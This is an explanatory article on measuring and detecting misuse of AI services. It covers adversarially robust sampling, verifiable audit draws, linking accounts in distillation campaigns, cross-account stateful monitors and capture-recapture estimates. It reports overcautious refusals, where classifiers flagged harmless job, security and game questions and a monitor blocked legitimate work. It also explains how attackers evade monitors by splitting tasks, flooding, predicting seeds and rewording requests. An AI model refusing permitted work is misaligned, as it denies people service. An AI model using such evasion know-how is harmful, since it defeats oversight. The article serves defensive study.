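If the groups are topics that never overlap, the dimension is 1, because the player can guess "no" until the first mistake, which reveals the topic. So the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of topics, even if there are millions. For the groups in the halving attack, "all numbers up to *b*", the dimension is infinite, because the opponent can keep choosing midpoints and telling the player that the guess was wrong. Alon and co-authors prove that a random sample can stay representative against an adaptive adversary exactly when a player can learn the groups in this kind of game.

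For traffic that doesn't respond to the sampler, a smaller quantity is enough to set the sample size. This is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of items that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups of the form "all numbers up to *b*", it is 1. A modest random sample therefore represents these groups well in ordinary traffic, and fails only when somebody adapts the traffic to the sample.

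Woodruff and Zhou's survey extends robustness to some methods that sample important items more heavily than others. This matters to companies that read more of the traffic their monitor flags as suspicious. The survey's methods don't measure harm, but they rely on the same principle that each random choice must be independent of everything the adversary has already seen.

### Does AI traffic meet the theorem's conditions?

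The company must list its groups before it sees the sample. Analysts often break this rule by noticing something interesting in a sample and then using the same sample to estimate how common it is. In the extreme case, a group defined as "these 20,000 conversations" makes up 100% of the sample but only 0.02% of the traffic. The clusters that a program such as Clio discovers have a milder form of this problem. A company can avoid it by finding groups in one half of the sample and measuring them in the other.

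It could also include every group that analysts might later define. Suppose they will write an instruction of up to 200 characters, which a fixed model will use to sort conversations. If there are 100 possible characters, there are about 10^400 possible instructions. The formula then requires about 18.5 million conversations at ε = 1%. A sample of that size lets analysts choose any of those instructions after seeing it.

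The company's random choices must also be unpredictable. If it reviewed every conversation whose serial number ended in 0000, anyone who could see the numbers could make harmful requests only in the others. A computer's random numbers usually come from a short starting value, the *seed*, and anyone who learns the seed can calculate them all. Woodruff and Zhou, discussing weighted sampling, warn that guarantees can fail if an adversary infers the seed, and call for fresh randomness at every step.

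Reusing an old random choice causes the same difficulty. Suppose a company picks 1% of accounts at random and reads everything they send for a year. A fraudster with 100 accounts will have, on average, one in the sample. When the company closes it, he carries on with the other 99, and reviewers see nothing more from him until the next draw. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because its items can't change after they arrive, whereas an account can change its behaviour after the company has chosen it. Drawing new accounts every week would reduce the problem.

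Finally, the guarantee requires every request to enter the stream and stay there, so it doesn't cover traffic that the company never stores or that users delete before a reviewer reads it.

When these conditions hold, a disguised request is as likely to be selected as any other, but reviewers may still fail to recognise that it is harmful.

### Flooding and limits per account

In the theorem, the population being sampled is all the traffic, whoever sent it. Suppose an actor writes a program that sends the invented service 100 million harmless conversations, doubling its traffic. The rate of harm falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and reviewers who read 20,000 random conversations should expect to find one harmful conversation instead of two. The sample is as accurate as before, but the traffic it represents now includes the conversations the actor added.

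A company can partly correct for this by reporting the number of harmful conversations as well as the rate, because the number is still 10,000. Flooding a whole service to halve the chance of discovery would also be very expensive.

Flooding a small stratum takes much less traffic. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, the monitor put 100,000 conversations in a suspicious stratum, including 900 scams, and reviewers read 10,000 of them. An actor who learned what triggers the monitor could add 100,000 harmless conversations to that stratum. Reviewers who still read 10,000 would then find about 45 scams instead of 90. Their estimate of the total would still be right on average, because each scam they found would count as 20 instead of 10.

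One defence is to choose accounts at random and then read one conversation from each. Another is to limit how many conversations each account can contribute to the pool from which the company draws. Imagine a small service with 1,000 ordinary accounts that have ten conversations each, and a flooder who sends another 10,000 conversations. The table shows the flooder's expected share of the sample:

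| Sampling method | Flood from one account | Flood from 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has an equal chance | 50% | 50% |
| One conversation from each randomly chosen account | 0.1% | 50% |
| At most ten conversations per account in the pool | 0.1% | 50% |

Both defences work well against a flooder with one account but fail against one with a thousand. To get around them, the flooder has to open more accounts instead of starting more conversations, so their value depends on how hard it is to open an account and whether the company can tell that many accounts belong to one actor.

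With a limit per account, the company also has to choose which conversations to keep. If it kept each account's first ten, a fraudster could begin with ten harmless ones. The company could instead take a reservoir sample of ten from each account, which gives all of the account's conversations an equal chance of being selected, however many there are.

Even then, a small sample from each account can miss harm in a very active one, as in the earlier example of six messages per user, and a fraudster can exploit this. If his account has 20 harmful conversations and he adds 1,980 harmless ones, the chance that its reservoir contains any harmful conversation falls from 100% to about 10%. Under Bernoulli sampling, the extra conversations wouldn't change the chance of keeping a harmful one. A company worried about both tactics could draw one sample by conversation and another by account, and investigate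 when their results differ greatly.

### How an outsider could check the draw

The discussion so far assumes that the company is honest, but a company that publishes a rate of harm has a reason to prefer a sample with little harm in it. An outsider who sees only the result can't easily tell whether the sample was drawn fairly. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studied this problem in audits of whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally. It showed that an organisation that controls the sample can choose one that looks representative and passes the audit when its full data would fail. Statistical tests detected some of these samples but missed carefully designed ones. The paper recommends large samples and advises auditors not to let the organisation freely choose which data they see.

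As a simple safeguard, the company can choose a random seed before the month begins and publish a *cryptographic hash* of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the original but nobody can feasibly reverse. When the company reveals the seed at the end of the month, outsiders can check that it matches the hash and repeat the draw, so the company can't switch seeds after seeing the results. But the company knows the seed all month, so it could give harmful conversations serial numbers that the draw will miss.

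A stronger method uses a random number that the company can't know in advance:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a rule for turning a random number into a sample.
2. At the end of the period, the company lists all the conversations and publishes a hash of the list. This commits it to the list without revealing anybody's messages.
3. A public source then produces a random number. It could be a lottery draw or a *randomness beacon*, a service that regularly publishes new random numbers.
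4. Anyone can combine the hash with the random number and calculate which entries on the list the rule selects.
5. The company gives the auditor those conversations, and the auditor checks that they match the list.

This also meets the theorem's unpredictability condition, because users send their requests before the number appears. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it has to complete the draw before then.

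Other fields already use parts of this method. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes several precedents. Election auditors fix a list of ballots before they draw a publicly seeded sample from it. RFC 3797, an internet procedure, selects committee members from a fixed pool using public random inputs announced beforehand. The US NIST beacon project describes combining a statement published in advance with a later beacon value, much as in step 4.

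The company must commit to the list before the random number is drawn. If the sample depended only on the hash of the list, the company could keep shuffling the list and recalculating the sample until it liked the result. With two harmful conversations expected in a sample of 20,000, about one draw in seven contains none, so the company would need only about seven attempts on average to get one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) identifies this weakness in a system for checking whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. A commitment stops the provider from changing its answer later, but doesn't stop it from trying many commitments in private first. The paper therefore requires someone outside the company to record that the commitment came before the random number.

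The company must not be able to ask for another draw either. If it could blame a technical fault whenever the sample looked bad, it would get the same seven attempts. *Seal, Then Sample* suggests that the service receiving the commitments should reject duplicates, tie any retry to the original request and record missed deadlines.

Several auditors could use the same draw. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a version for testing models, in which the parties fix the model and scoring rules before a lottery determines the test set. Anyone can then reconstruct the set from the lottery result. With live traffic, outsiders could check which entries the rule selected, but only people with permission could read the corresponding conversations.

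A fair draw from the list doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the company could leave conversations out before publishing the hash. An auditor could test for this by sending requests through ordinary accounts and asking the company to prove that each one is on the list. If the company had left out 1% of conversations at random, 300 test requests would have about a 95% chance of exposing the omission. If it had left out only conversations that its monitor flagged, the auditor would need to send requests that the monitor also flags. The auditor would also need to check the labels, because the company could label harmful conversations as harmless.

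A search of research papers found several proposals of this kind, but no AI developer or auditor that uses one on live traffic. A company may have announced such a system outside those papers. Most of the components exist, and the cryptography requires few resources compared with reviewing the conversations. It is probably harder to persuade a company to let an outsider read private conversations that the company didn't choose.

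## How can many accounts be recognised as one actor?

Limits per account, like any other rule applied to individual accounts, work only if the company can tell which accounts belong to the same actor. Suppose the invented service reviews every account with three or more suspicious conversations in a month. Reviewers will look at a fraudster who has 30 such conversations in one account. If he instead has one in each of 30 accounts, the rule never applies to him, and a count of suspicious users includes him 30 times.

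Harmful work can be divided into parts that each look harmless, so reading each conversation more carefully may not help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, they talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nobody could see the deception from a single exchange.

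In the 2024 Clio case, too, the accounts asking for search-engine keywords looked suspicious only as a group.

### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

The largest case Anthropic has reported involves *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to distil Claude without permission. It attributes to them over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

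Dividing 151 million exchanges by 3,500 accounts gives about 43,000 per account, which is too high because 3,500 counts only the accounts in use at the peak. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic then moved to a second pool. Even if the first pool had carried all the exchanges, the average would have been about 30,000 per account.

The daily figure is more reliable. At the peak, the average account sent about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Other campaigns were much less conspicuous. The Alibaba figures in the second row below come from a letter Anthropic sent in June, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), and the others come from the September report.

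| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at the peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time but differ greatly in the number of accounts, and the September report does not explain why. A limit of 200 requests a day would have stopped most of the traffic in the first row, but perhaps very little in the last two, where the average account sent no more requests than an ordinary person's.

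A campaign of this size can badly distort figures that count messages. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day from a million accounts. Coding makes up 30% of exchanges and is the main use of 30% of accounts. One exchange in 10,000 is harmful. A single actor then adds 3 million coding requests a day from 3,500 accounts.

| | Before | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, as a share of exchanges | 30% | 46% |
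| Coding accounts, as a share of accounts | 30% | 30.2% |
| Harmful exchanges, if nobody notices the campaign | 1 in 10,000 | 0.77 in 10,000 |
| Harmful exchanges, if the company counts the campaign as harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 23% |

Someone tracking the topics would think that users had taken up coding, then that they had suddenly stopped when the company banned the accounts. The measured rate of harm would be slightly lower than before if investigators had not recognised the campaign, and more than 2,000 times as high if they had. Reviewers who read a random sample of exchanges would spend nearly a quarter of their time on one actor.

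Counting accounts reduces the distortion here, but would not in every case. Most of the Moonshot accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so an analyst counting users by country would have recorded thousands of new users there, although the accounts belonged to a network that passed on requests for a company in China.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and does not appear to have replied publicly since. Others have disputed the accusations. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the June allegation an attempt to hold back China's technology and said distillation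 is common across the industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of illicit distillation in September. China's commerce ministry has rejected a US accusation that Moonshot distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

Anthropic's claim has some outside support. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also names Alibaba, though the agencies may have relied partly on what AI companies told them. Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence, but outsiders can't inspect the accounts. They have to trust Anthropic both that the accounts worked together and that Alibaba was behind them.

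### Signals that two accounts belong together

Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity in *metadata*, the information about a request other than its content. Its case studies also mention payment methods, email addresses and the *proxies* (relay computers that hide where a request comes from) through which people logged in. The agencies' advisory adds signs based on timing, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). All of these signs have innocent explanations too:

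| Signal | Reported example | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Virtual or stolen cards | Firms that issue virtual cards to staff, and victims of card theft |
| Registration | Disposable or randomly generated email addresses | People who want privacy |
| Network | Logins through proxies that banned accounts had used | Colleagues, students or customers of the same privacy service |
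| Timing | Constant use with no idle periods, or new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits | Businesses that run automated agents |
| Content | The same fixed prompt in every request | People using the same app or template |

Content shared across accounts can be strong evidence that one actor is behind them. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic says every request contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute the activity to a single effort. Anthropic describes the prompt in its own report but doesn't say how much the attribution depended on it.

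The same signal would have been much weaker against Moonshot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Those requests came from real people doing unrelated tasks, so there was no reason to expect the requests to resemble each other.

Investigators usually have to combine signals, because a single signal is rarely enough to link accounts to one actor. Suppose one pair of accounts in a million belongs to the same actor, and half of these pairs share a network address, as does one in 10,000 unrelated pairs. Among a billion pairs, 1,000 would belong to the same actor, and 500 of those would share an address. About 100,000 unrelated pairs would share one too, so only about 0.5% of the pairs that share an address would belong to the same actor.

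Suppose that a fifth of the pairs that belong together use the same long prompt, compared with one in 5,000 unrelated pairs. If the two signals are independent, 100 of the 500 genuine matches remain, along with 20 of the 100,000 false ones. So 83% of the pairs that match on both signals belong together.

But the signals may not be independent. Colleagues who share an office network may also share a prompt that their employer wrote. If a tenth of the unrelated pairs with the same address also use the same prompt, 10,000 false matches remain instead of 20, and a match on both signals is right only 1% of the time. A company that combined the two signals as if they were independent would be far too confident in its matches.

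Errors can also spread when a program builds groups from matched pairs. If account A matches B, and B matches C, the program may treat all three as one actor. One student who logs in through a proxy that a fraud ring also uses could then connect the ring's ten accounts to a university's 5,000.

Conversely, one account can have several actors behind it. Anthropic found one account that was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Investigators had traced its operator's logins to proxies shared with a banned group of accounts. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So network evidence may correctly identify a proxy service but give little indication of which customer sent a particular request.

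### What identity checks add

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, they can require users to verify their identity. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. The same passport presented for 50 accounts links them much more strongly than a shared network address does. Banned accounts are also harder to replace if each new one needs a different document.

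In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities, which shows how quickly an actor can replace banned accounts. The case isn't evidence that identity checks fail, because the report doesn't state whether those subscriptions had gone through one.

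Even a perfect identity check establishes only who opened an account. In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The registered owner was a victim, so the check would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. A shell company might have genuine registration papers, so staff would also need to find out who owns the company.

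Identity checks also burden honest people, some of whom lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring checks only for suspicious accounts spares most users, but the company then depends on its other signals to decide which accounts to check.

### Matching requests across accounts as they arrive

A monitor can also look for related requests without working out who owns the accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that tasks split across several prompts easily evaded detectors that read one prompt at a time, while monitors that kept a memory of earlier prompts showed promise. However, these monitors relied on each user keeping the same account, and an attacker can switch accounts.

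Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that remembers requests from all accounts together. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request with the rest of its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor converts the conversation into an embedding and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. It adds the conversation to nearby clusters, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
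3. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, with duplicates removed, in order of their scores. The monitor adds up the highest few.
4. If that total passes a threshold, or the new request has a high score by itself, a second model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the company refuses any request that scores above 0.8, and calls the second model when a cluster's three highest scores add up to more than 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. A monitor that checks each request separately allows all three. But the scores add up to 1.55, so the third request goes to the second model, which has access to what the other two accounts were asking for. In the real system, each of the few highest-scoring conversations must also meet a minimum score, so a large number of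 nearly harmless requests can't trigger a review.

The monitor has to do this while a user is waiting, so reclustering all the traffic for every request, the way Clio clusters a finished sample, would be far too slow. Instead, the monitor compares each new request with the centres of the existing clusters. If a million earlier conversations are grouped into 5,000 clusters, it makes 5,000 comparisons rather than a million.

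### How well it worked on simulated traffic

To create harmful traffic, Brown and colleagues wrote a program that spreads a computer-security exercise over several accounts. They hid 50 of these campaigns among recordings of AI agents doing coding and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. They compared their method with a standard monitor that used the same language model to judge each conversation separately.

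| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With memory | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. This measure is generous to the monitor, since an attacker may carry on after a refusal.

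The monitor with memory did better at both levels, but Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show by how much, because the results for the two levels use settings with different refusal rates for harmless conversations. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the monitor had to refuse a larger share of harmless conversations at the higher level, 4.3% compared with roughly 3% at the lower one. As traffic grows, more harmless but slightly suspicious requests will probably land in the same clusters as an attack.

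Real traffic could be much harder than the test. In the invented service, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, which is 100 times the ratio in the harder test. Refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations would affect about 1.5 million a month. Even in the test, one set of traffic had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At the same rate, the monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. With these error rates, it seems better suited to choosing groups for people to investigate than to refusing requests automatically.

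It also caught campaigns earlier. At the higher level of harmless traffic, the paper's measure of time to detection fell by about a third, from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4. Some of that improvement comes from catching more campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign as if it were detected at the end of the attack. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests. Most of the rest had to wait for the second model.

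Simulating the traffic probably made the task easier. The researchers treated all the security exercises as harmful and mixed them with coding and web tasks, so the monitor mainly had to tell security work from other work. In real traffic, a developer has to tell attackers from the many people who test and defend computer systems for a living, and their requests can look almost the same.

The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, which real attackers can't. The testers found changing the vocabulary of related requests could scatter a campaign over neighbouring clusters and delay a review. They also found ambiguous conversations stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version addresses both problems by checking several nearby clusters and using only the most suspicious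 evidence.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts built up in other sessions, because attackers reused variations of the same trick even when they switched accounts. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough effort, someone can still disguise the parts of a task well enough to hide them.

### Wrong groups and slow reviews

A monitor with a shared memory can refuse one user's request because of what other users asked. If 50 students received the same security exercise and asked a model for help on the same evening, their requests would probably fall into one cluster, with moderately suspicious scores from 50 accounts. The second model in Brown and colleagues' system has instructions to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because a request mentions a security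 competition. But the instructions also include a warning that the model's policy may block legitimate defensive work.

Grouping by account details creates similar problems for people who share an office, a university network or a payment card. Resold access is harder to judge. Some customers of a proxy service know they are evading a ban, but Anthropic says Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's own model. A company that treats everyone behind a proxy as one actor overstates what that actor did and understates how many people were involved.

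These errors are the main argument for having people review a group before the company acts. A person can notice, for example, that 50 accounts belong to a class of students. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators usually review suspicious activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then ban the accounts involved. Anthropic also prefers to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them individually, so that it can act against the whole operation.

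Reading a random sample makes a large group quicker to review. At 15 minutes per account, reading all 3,500 accounts would take 875 hours, but reading a random 100 would take 25. If none of the 100 looked innocent, the rule of three would put the share of innocent accounts in the whole group below 3%. That could still be about 100 people, so the company would need to give them a quick way to appeal.

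But even 25 hours can be too long. At the Alibaba campaign's peak, a day's delay would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges. In another case in Anthropic's report, hackers took only about three hours to get from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on review alone. When it is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the associated accounts.

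A sensible compromise is to act immediately when the action is easy to reverse and wait for a human reviewer when it isn't. A company can refuse one request or ask for proof of identity within seconds, and an honest user loses little. Closing thousands of accounts or reporting somebody to the police can usually wait.

The US agencies also suggest moving suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them. This avoids alerting attackers and may keep them from switching to new accounts. Mistakes are hardest to correct with this response, because an innocent customer who gets worse answers has no refusal or ban to appeal.

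## How much harmful use goes undetected?

Most of what a company knows about harmful users comes from the ones it has caught, who may be very different from the ones it hasn't. Suppose the invented service has 800 careless offenders and 200 careful ones. Its monitors catch half of the careless offenders but only one in 20 of the careful ones, so its records contain 400 careless offenders and 10 careful ones. Careful offenders make up 20% of all offenders but only 2.4% of those caught. An investigator who studied those records would conclude that nearly all offenders are careless. If the company trained its next monitor on the same records, the monitor would mostly get better at catching careless offenders.

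### What published cases can show

Somebody had to find each case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, and then staff had to choose it for publication. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

One well-documented case is enough to establish that splitting up a task can help an attacker. In that case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building spying software, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into smaller sessions.

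The report is much weaker evidence about what most offenders are like. Many of its cases come from China, Russia and Iran, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Signs of evading that restriction can lead Anthropic to check an account, so it may be more likely to find offenders in those countries than in ones it serves. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location but told Claude their employers and job titles. More discreet propagandists would have been harder to identify. Anthropic makes a similar point about biology, saying that people who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated.

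Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience. That may be true of the ones it found, some of which it stopped before they could build a following, but the ones it missed had more time to grow.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. It included only accounts with enough detail to do this, so the 832 are a subset of the banned accounts, which are a subset of the harmful ones.

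| Finding among the 832 accounts | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 560 used AI to write malware | At least 560 accounts did this | Two-thirds of all hackers who misuse Claude do this |
| 54 used AI to move through a network they had broken into | At least 54 accounts did this | Only 6.5% of such hackers do this |
| 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Many banned hackers used it | Hackers prefer it to chat, since coding sessions may simply leave more detail |
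| The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year | The accounts in the study changed | Hackers as a whole became more dangerous |

Better detection alone could explain the last result. Suppose each half of the year had 1,000 low-risk hackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones, and Anthropic always caught 20% of the low-risk group. If it caught 10% of the higher-risk group in the first half and 25% in the second, higher-risk hackers would rise from 100 of 300 known cases (33%) to 250 of 450 (56%).

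Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a growing number of hackers who used AI for work inside a victim's network. This suggests a real change, but better detection could have revealed more of those hackers too. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so updating them could change both which accounts Anthropic finds and how it scores them. Anthropic has since expanded its detection of techniques associated with high scores. Next year's banned accounts may therefore look riskier even if hackers behave as before.

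Selection can also hide differences between offenders. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled hackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An unskilled person who tried only two or three techniques might go unnoticed, or might leave too little detail to be included in the study. Leaving out such people would make unskilled hackers look more versatile than they are.

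### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population, including the fish they never catch, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and measuring what share of a second catch is marked. This method, *capture-recapture*, can in principle also estimate how many harmful campaigns go undetected.

Suppose one detector finds 200 campaigns, another finds 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The second detector found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all campaigns, then its 150 must be 30% of the total:

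total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different campaigns, so they missed about 210 of an estimated total of 500. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 420 to 580.

This assumes that campaigns that evade one detector are no more likely than others to evade the second. But a good disguise may hide a campaign from both. In the table, 800 of the 1,000 campaigns are disguised, yet the company gets the same three counts as before.

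| | Crude campaigns | Disguised campaigns | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by the first detector | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Found by the second detector | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Found by both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Found by neither | 44 | 666 | 710 |

The company still estimates 500 campaigns, half the true number, and believes it has missed 210 when it has missed 710. The confidence interval lies well below 1,000 because it accounts only for random variation.

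To see where the error comes from, let *a* and *b* be the chances that the first and second detectors find a particular campaign. On average,

estimate ≈ true total × (mean of a × mean of b) / (mean of a × b)

Here the estimate is 1,000 × (0.20 × 0.15) / 0.06 = 500. It is too low when campaigns that are hard for one detector to catch also tend to be hard for the other.

If the company could sort the campaigns it found into crude and disguised ones, it could estimate each group separately. That would give 200 crude campaigns (120 × 90 / 54) and 800 disguised ones (80 × 60 / 6), which are both correct. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only six campaigns, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot. And if there were another 1,000 campaigns that neither detector could ever find, every count would stay the same, so the estimates would miss them.

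Even a weak correlation between detectors can matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured the correlation between two detectors of AI-written text, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always agree. Their false alarms on human writing were almost unrelated, but their misses on AI-written text had a correlation of 0.27 in one test collection and 0.18 in another. The paper warns that the correlated misses make its estimate of AI-written pages too low. The paper also leaves out a third detector, which came from the same developer as one of the others and may share its weaknesses.

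In the example of 1,000 campaigns, a correlation of about 0.21 halves the estimate because each detector finds so few campaigns. If each detector found 70% of campaigns, the same correlation would make the estimate only about 8% too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company closes a campaign's accounts as soon as the first detector finds it, the second may not be able to find it. The overlap might then fall from 60 to 30, which would double the estimate if the other counts stayed the same. The company can avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored traffic.

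More detectors can help. HRDAG (2015), a group that estimates how many killings are missing from human rights records, uses three or more lists to estimate how the lists depend on each other. But *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* (Wesson et al., 2022) warns that the wrong statistical model can give an incorrect or even implausible total. A company would probably do better to combine detectors that rely on different evidence, such as the content of requests and the payment details of accounts, than to add another language model that reads the same text.

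### When two judges disagree

Anthropic has looked for weaknesses in its safety classifiers by comparing their flags with ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tamkin and colleagues had the model rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample from Claude.ai. They then averaged these ratings within each of Clio's clusters and compared them with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so clusters that Claude rated as more concerning usually had a larger share of flagged conversations.

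The disagreements were more useful, showing that the classifiers had flagged many harmless conversations about job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

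These percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in a concerning cluster may be acceptable. If half of the roleplay conversations broke the rules and every flag was correct, recall would be 62% rather than 31%. Averages can also hide disagreement about individual conversations. Two judges that each flagged 50 of the 100 conversations in a cluster would have the same average even if they never flagged the same conversation.

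Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's concern scores as ground truth for this comparison. That was a reasonable way to find problems worth investigating, but the scores are another model's ratings of the same text. When two models disagree about whether a conversation is harmful, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar examples or follow the same written policy. Both would probably rate a fraudster's polite message about a parcel delivery as harmless, because nothing in it reveals the fraud.

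High agreement is also easy to achieve when harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, two judges that never flag anything will agree on every conversation and be right about 99.99% of them. To check the judges, the company needs evidence that neither of them used, such as a victim's report.

### Planting known cases

A company can estimate how many harmful cases a monitor misses by planting some itself and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted conversations, it probably catches between 83% and 94% of conversations like those.

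Recall measured on one kind of planted campaign may not apply to other kinds. Suppose the company with 1,000 campaigns plants copies of the crude ones. Its two detectors together find 156 of the 200 crude campaigns, so the test should show a recall of about 78%. The company then divides the 290 real campaigns it has found by 0.78 and estimates a total of about 370. The true total is 1,000, so its recall across all campaigns is only 29%.

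*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a real example of a test that doesn't show how much a detector would miss in practice, although it concerns faulty work by AI agents rather than misuse by people. Researchers planted 50 hidden failures in the work of agents that extract information from technical datasheets. A detector found all 50 and raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary results. But its two rules checked whether the agent had navigated the document and cross-checked its answer, and the researchers had created the failures by removing the tools for exactly those steps. The paper acknowledges that the perfect recall was built into the test. Neither rule would catch an agent that used both tools on the wrong datasheet.

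Planted cases can also expose a detector's blind spot if researchers examine the results closely. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers fed faults to agents and examined how they responded. The detector's rule could not represent one response, which the paper calls "quiet replacement" and which accounted for 10% to 85% of the fault events that the researchers could classify.

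The best way to test misuse monitors is to plant attacks disguised in several ways and report recall for each type of disguise. Kramár and colleagues did something similar in their offline tests of Gemini's monitors, which missed far more of the attacks disguised as stories than of the short, plain ones. A single recall figure for both kinds of attack would depend on how many of each the researchers had included.

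*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes using planted cases to test human reviewers too. This matters because a company may treat its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers when it tests a monitor.

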